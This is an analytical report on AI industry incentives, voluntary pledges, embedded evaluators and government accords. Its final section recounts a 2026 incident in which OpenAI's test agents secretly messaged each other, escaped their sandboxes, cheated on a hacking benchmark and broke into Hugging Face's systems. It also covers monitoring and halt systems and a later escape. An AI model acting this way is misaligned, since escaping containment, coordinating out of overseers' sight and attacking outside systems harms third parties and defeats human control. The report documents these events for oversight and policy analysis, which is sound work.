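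This is one of the clearest cases of users changing an AI company's conduct. The model they got restored was the one at the centre of the families' lawsuits, and the Raines sued less than three weeks later. It was reasonable for users to want GPT-4o back, since most of them presumably enjoyed it and came to no harm. But customers press for what is good for themselves, and the few people a product badly harms may be unable to complain.

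The largest boycott began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Altman conceded within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

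It is hard to say how much of that the boycott achieved, because employees and legal critics were objecting at the same time. OpenAI kept the contract. The 295% rise is also smaller than it sounds. If one user in 1,000 normally removes the app on a given day, about four in 1,000 did so that day.

Consumer pressure works best on faults that customers can see, such as a fawning tone or a contract reported in the news. Customers also notice when a filter blocks a harmless request, but almost none will notice that a model's safeguards against biological weapons are weak. Competition for customers therefore probably rewards the company that blocks less on that kind of risk.

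### Small teams that build something useful

Outsiders can also put models to good use. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight non-profit projects in seven countries, mainly through interviews with 17 of the developers and subject experts behind them. One project, Shiksha Copilot, helps about 1,100 Indian teachers write lesson plans. GPT-4 wrote good plans in English but did poorly in Kannada, a language of southern India, so the team had GPT-4 write each plan in English and a smaller Indian model translate it.

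A general test of the model would probably have missed many of the faults. For a lesson on nutrition, the model suggested Caesar salad as an example for children in rural India who had never seen one. The team instructed it to use Indian examples, then divided the state of Karnataka into three regions with different food, climate and dialect. Each plan now includes examples from several regions for the teacher to choose from. Teachers also wouldn't use a plan, however good, unless it followed the government's format, because they had to hand it to their supervisors.

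Other projects had similar surprises. A reading-assessment tool trained on recordings from noise-cancelling microphones performed poorly in real, noisy surroundings, so its developers collected the data again. A veterinary chatbot gave Tamil-speaking farmers treatments for goats when they asked about lambs, because the two words are similar. It had fewer than 500 users, so experts could catch the mistake while few animals were at risk. By contrast, OpenAI's flattering update reached hundreds of millions of people in days.

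These projects relied mostly on people for safety. Teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades, or 4,800 per state. At 20 minutes per plan, which is a guess, that is 1,600 hours per state, and they have to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. One expert on the project told the researchers that this threatens its future. PROMPTS, which answers questions from about 350,000 pregnant women and new mothers in Africa by text message, sends medical and urgent questions to human staff. Its team trained its own language model because existing ones barely supported some of the languages. A developer argued that waiting a year for something better could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

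The point about the drawbacks of caution is fair, but Dennison and colleagues describe how the systems were built and used, without measuring whether pupils learned more or mothers were healthier. They chose projects that were already running, so they may have missed projects that failed, and two of the four researchers had helped develop three of the tools. The researchers also found that the project teams had no time to deal with subtler harms, such as caste bias.

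Human review becomes harder when AI produces the work faster than people can read it. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five software practitioners, four of whom said AI-written code had put more pressure on review. One estimated that checking a piece of AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. Another described the problem as code that is "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A third described a project where AI-written code accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to throw away a major feature and rebuild it.

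The teams responded by writing down their intentions before the AI started, turning recurring complaints into automatic checks, and saving human attention for design decisions. In an accompanying survey, 8 of 50 respondents said responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. The respondents were alumni of one Swiss institution, so this is weak evidence, but it is worrying for small teams because an engineer who doesn't feel responsible for a piece of code has little reason to hold it back.

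### The unilateralist's curse

One person may be enough to release a dangerous tool, even though building a useful system such as Shiksha Copilot takes many people's cooperation. Suppose ten people can each publish a tool that helps attackers break into hospitals, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, but each has an independent 10% chance of deciding that publishing is acceptable. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

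Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that somebody does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Each person's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error, and the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time, but at least one member of a group of four does so about half the time. Someone who publishes an open-weight model can't take it back when the others object.

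Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way is to share evidence and reasoning beforehand, which may persuade the optimist. This isn't always possible, since the evidence itself may be dangerous to share. Another is for each person to estimate the act's value assuming everyone else has considered it and declined. In the example, each person's chance of approving would have to fall from 10% to about 1% to bring the group's chance back to 10%.

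The remaining remedy changes who decides without requiring anyone to change their opinion. People can follow an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as "comply in action, defy in thought." If a majority of the ten had to approve the hospital tool, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. That figure depends on the ten making independent mistakes. If they had all read the same misleading article, they might all approve the tool, and a vote would not prevent the mistake.

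One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such pressures may sometimes outweigh the curse.

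The objection is strong for whistleblowing and weak for releasing dangerous tools, because the curse depends on everyone who holds back doing so for the common good. Nine employees who keep quiet about a hidden test result may be protecting their jobs or shares, so their silence is poor evidence that disclosure would do harm. But if nine independent researchers find the same way past a model's safeguards and none publishes it, they have given up some fame, and a tenth who finds it should consider that they may have had a good reason. The tenth can still report it privately to the developer, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their results, and publish once the developer has had time to fix it.

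The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block something good. If any one of ten officials can veto a chatbot that would help a health service's patients, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that patients never get it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and a majority vote helps here too.

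## Voluntary pledges under competition

A company that breaks an agreement to develop AI carefully can test less, release sooner and take its rivals' customers. Ten researchers who agree to keep a dangerous tool secret have much less to gain by breaking their agreement, because doing so would bring them little but fame.

### Why a careful company can lose

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between careful and fast development. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's earnings and the second is B's.

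| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B each choose whether to race or take care. If B takes care, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by taking care. A therefore earns 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to take care doesn't change these payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking its promise.

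If the expected penalty for racing is above 1, a company does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than a racing company can earn in this game.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the dilemma depends on how the outcomes rank, not on the exact numbers. It disputes the ranking because racing also raises the risk of disaster for the racer and makes rivals more likely to race. A company that saw a 10% chance of losing 15 in a disaster would expect to lose 1.5 by racing and gain only 1, so it would take care even without a fine. But companies disagree about the risk, and most of the damage from an epidemic or a large cyberattack would fall on other people.

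Companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other cheats, then races in every round after that. A company that cheats earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while an honest company earns 3 every time. Cheating then brings no expected gain as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But this requires that each company can see what the other is doing and expects another round. A company that expects the winner of this round to dominate the industry permanently has no reason to worry about retaliation.

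*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development partly because of how they had started, what their opponents did and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. Experimental participants are a poor stand-in for a board of directors, but the result suggests that cautious managers may cut corners once they think they are losing.

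### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how safe to be, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

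Suppose two teams know each other's skills and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − *d*, which would earn it slightly less than *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. It will let the leader win if that is at least as much, so the most safety the leader can choose and still win is

*s* = *d* / *e*

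or full safety if *d* / *e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.4 and total enmity, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With half as much enmity, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. In one example, two completely hostile teams each have a skill level that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the leader is ahead by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. With five fully informed teams, the average lead shrinks to a sixth and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

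These percentages aren't forecasts, because *Racing to the Precipice* assumes one race with one winner. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and a company that loses one round can try again. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about publishing how fast each company is progressing. Companies do need information about rivals' safety measures, to tell whether the others are keeping their promises.

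Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice, whereas evolutionary models assume that people copy whatever has been working. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers use extra resources and advance more slowly, and the number of steps to the prize can be small or large. Regulation helps where unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. Where the risk is low enough, all the developers do better by moving fast, and regulation only hinders them. However, only the unsafe developer bears the risk in this model, so it leaves out harm to bystanders, which is the main reason to regulate AI.

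*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) adds users and regulators to the developers. Users decide whether to adopt a system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for proper checks. If regulators gain nothing from proper checks, lax regulators spread, unsafe developers follow, and users stop adopting. The researchers found two ways to prevent this. Rewarding regulators for effective work produces some safe development if the systems aren't too risky for users. Letting users see how good the regulator is, and adopt a system only if the regulator is effective, works if regulating isn't too expensive.

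The second remedy puts a heavy burden on users. Few job applicants in New York could have known that the city barely enforced its hiring law, and applicants couldn't choose which software would assess them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often, and concludes that when checking is hard, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play all three parts, and the models trusted less and cheated more than the theory predicted.

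### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also reward careful companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. When a careful company publishes a safety technique, others can copy it. When it publishes its risk analyses, outsiders can oversee the industry better. Good practices also attract talented people, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

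In the two-company game, suppose that staff and customers worth *t* leave a racing company for a careful rival. The racer then earns 4 − *t* and the careful company earns *t*. If *t* is above 1, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. A smaller *t* still lowers the fine a regulator needs. At *t* = 0.6, an expected penalty just above 0.4 is enough, so with a 25% chance of detection the fine must exceed 1.6, instead of 4 when *t* = 0.

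Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and California later made such frameworks compulsory. But the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why the others followed. Filters have spread less well. Anthropic described its classifiers publicly in early 2025, but about a year and a half later FAR.AI still found Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak.

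Recruits and customers can only reward precautions they can see. A job candidate can mention a company's public safety framework in an interview, but hardly anyone outside the company knows how well it protects its model weights. The race to the top should therefore work less well for precautions that outsiders can't see, including some of the most important ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring story but has a small worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think it wants to hear about. The larger objection is that by staying near the front, Anthropic pushes rivals to build more powerful models sooner as well as to copy its safety work. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the spread of those precautions doesn't make up for the faster development.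 Amodei concedes this tension, and also that a company can exert some of this influence without leading. A careful company could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

### What Amodei asked for, and what Anthropic did alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about failures like the OpenAI incident.

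Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult (competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products). Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies.

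In his November essay, he turned this into five principles for a federal law. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises them and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports with redactions |
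| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or internal training | Invites outside reviews, with no announced power to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Gives such access to a team from the nonprofit METR |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
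| Pacing | No training or deployment of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases |

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse classifiers improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

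Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so he is probably right that this is a real sacrifice, though a temporary one, since he describes the measures as experiments. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. It is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait he wants the law to require, and safety researchers can use the model in the meantime. The two-company game predicts this difference, because a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

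Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8%. One day's trading is weak evidence of whether Anthropic will lose customers over the delay. The announcement may also have reassured investors who feared an accident or a government ban.

It is also unclear whether rivals will follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's leap to self-improvement only the day before.

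A law along Amodei's lines would also suit Anthropic, which already does some of what it would require. Limiting how fast companies can move tends to keep the leader ahead. These benefits are a reason to examine the details, but they don't make the proposal wrong. Parts of it run against Anthropic's interest, and a company looking only for protection would have asked for the opposite. Mowshowitz's quotations from the essay show that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

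### Evaluators with a desk but no badge

The political scientist Dave Karpf makes the best-developed objection to relying on embedded evaluators in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the company to capture its evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that if the company's backers pay evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators will depend on those backers, and if evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

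In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that evaluators must have relevant expertise and no equity in the company. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space but can require them to redact sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first report from this work on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR accepted no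 payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

The report contains evidence for and against Karpf. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two and said Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better, a criticism that a captured evaluator would probably have left out.

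But readers have to take most of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports that reason, since teams that know more about each other's progress take more risks. But the redactions also keep outsiders from checking the conclusion, and the company being assessed chose what to redact. A regulator that could read the full version would solve much of this problem without revealing anything to competitors.

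Karpf's point about money applies better to other evaluators than to METR. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Anthropic's evaluators also include the consulting firm Accenture, which has a large business helping clients use Claude. Unlike METR, Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it may still do honest work.

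His argument about state backing is correct but incomplete. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it and hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. Evaluators need both a legal right to stay and someone willing to act on their findings.

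### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it recommends for companies with frontier models:

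- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

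This is a sensible structure, much like the one large banks use. Each layer checks the one before it, and the board can't easily claim it wasn't told about a problem. But *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already had several of the recommended practices in place. Controls of this sort had not stopped OpenAI's model from getting out. According to Mascellino, the auditor's findings go to the board and not to the public, so rivals can't check whether a signatory is keeping its pledge.

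The accord creates no legal duties, so in the two-company game the expected penalty for breaking it is zero. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

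This was the administration's second voluntary arrangement in four months. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a 2 June order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had revoked a Biden order that placed binding requirements on developers.

The accord could still have some effect. Anthropic mentioned the accord when announcing METR's access, although the company had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. A company that publicly endorsed the accord and then ignored it would also risk consumer-protection and negligence cases, as it would if it ignored its own safety framework.

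### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and telling users when AI had generated images or audio. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, broke each commitment into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on public evidence of those actions. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

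A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might guard its weights well without describing how. The method can also favour companies that publish a lot. Both problems seriously limit how well the scores measure conduct. But the pledge was supposed to reassure the public, and a promise nobody can check does that badly. The low score for weights also fits the weakness in the race to the top, because companies get little credit for precautions outsiders can't see.

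Later assessments are not much better. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks, grades companies on their general safety practices, and its best grade in December 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Many did, but xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish the final version within three months but took about six. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

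In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise in its safety framework to hold back a model if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. *TIME* reported that under the revised version, Anthropic would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The old promise required Anthropic to be careful even when its rival raced, which has a payoff of 0 in the table. The new one is easier to keep but gives less protection, since the public needs care most when the race is close. The delay in November, when Anthropic was at or near the front, is consistent with the weaker version.

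### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In the same week that Anthropic revised its framework, it kept a promise at considerable risk to its business. The US Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use.

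Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of 27 February to drop the two limits. He threatened to use a Cold War production law to force Anthropic to comply, or to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. The department said that it had no intention of using AI for illegal surveillance, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Amodei refused to drop the limits, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI could learn from data the government can buy.

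When the deadline came, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that night. xAI had already accepted the department's terms, and the press reported in April that Google had too. Rivals began to replace Anthropic, much as other contractors had replaced Google after it left Project Maven.

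OpenAI said its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It differed from Anthropic on who would enforce these limits. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract, whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and relied on existing law, technical safeguards it would run itself, and the involvement of its own staff. OpenAI's approach protects people less if the law is permissive or changes. But OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance after the public backlash, so Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's terms, even though it didn't stop the sale.

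The refusal cost Anthropic less than it had seemed likely to. Even at its maximum value, the lost contract was worth little more than one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the publicity brought Claude new customers. The label was the bigger danger, because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under another statute while it considered the case.

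A smaller company might not have survived long enough to find this out. In the two-company game, a careful company can at worst earn nothing, but here the customer also threatened to punish it. A company that withstands such pressure can still limit only its own product. If Congress banned the two uses, the department would have to comply no matter which supplier it chose.

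## How all three acted on OpenAI's 2026 containment failure

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published detailed accounts, and a California law on frontier models was already in force, so it is possible to see what software, law and people each did about the failure.

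### From the first message to the disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training research models it never meant to release. It ran their actions in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, only a connection to an internal service for installing software. AI agents working on separate tasks found that they could leave each other messages on that service, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

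| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed messages and internet access in late May |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service, which crashed | Security staff began repairs, but their leaders didn't know what the messages meant |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and had restarted its tests |
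| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it made the connection to Hugging Face |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its part in the incident and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. It said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) added a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

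The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read the test's public code and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

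### The only layer that was on

OpenAI was relying on the sandbox. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had weakened their refusals and left out the classifiers it uses in its products. That is a sensible way to run such a test, since the result would otherwise partly reflect those safeguards.

It doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, however, because a program that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. When the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws to get out of the sandbox, there was no second safeguard to catch them.

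OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This result is more encouraging, but a company can't always run a model that way when it wants to measure the model's full hacking ability.

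Training restrained some agents but not others. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and took no part. One recognised that it had no permission to attack an outside company and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that a training run used to produce the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made such behaviour more likely. It is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

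Guardrails also hindered Hugging Face as it investigated the attack, which was carried out by models with their own filters off. The company wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the filters on the commercial models it tried first couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users.

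### Two pauses and a halt system

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

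OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A month later, another model escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made since July had not been enough. On 20 September, a research model that was meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and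 a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working until staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

Detection had still improved greatly. In the earlier case, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 54 days after an agent first connected to the internet.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed on 1 October after barring internet access from frontier training. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe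 enough to go ahead. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a safety case should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That is a good rule, but the September run had a safety case, and one of its main assumptions was false. That autumn, OpenAI also began a campaign to search its own research systems for ways out, which tests such assumptions directly.

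OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought the new safeguards together. They include a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and it also stops the models if it breaks down. This should prevent what happened in September, when a fault let the work continue.

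The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to intervene. Under the August rules, the alert and human check before that decision could take an hour, and in July the agents got through much of Hugging Face in a weekend. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This has happened at OpenAI twice, and the automatic stop removes the human delay, provided it works this time.

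### Why SB 53 did not apply

California told reporters that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What SB 53 covers | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Nobody died or was injured |
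| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | The damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
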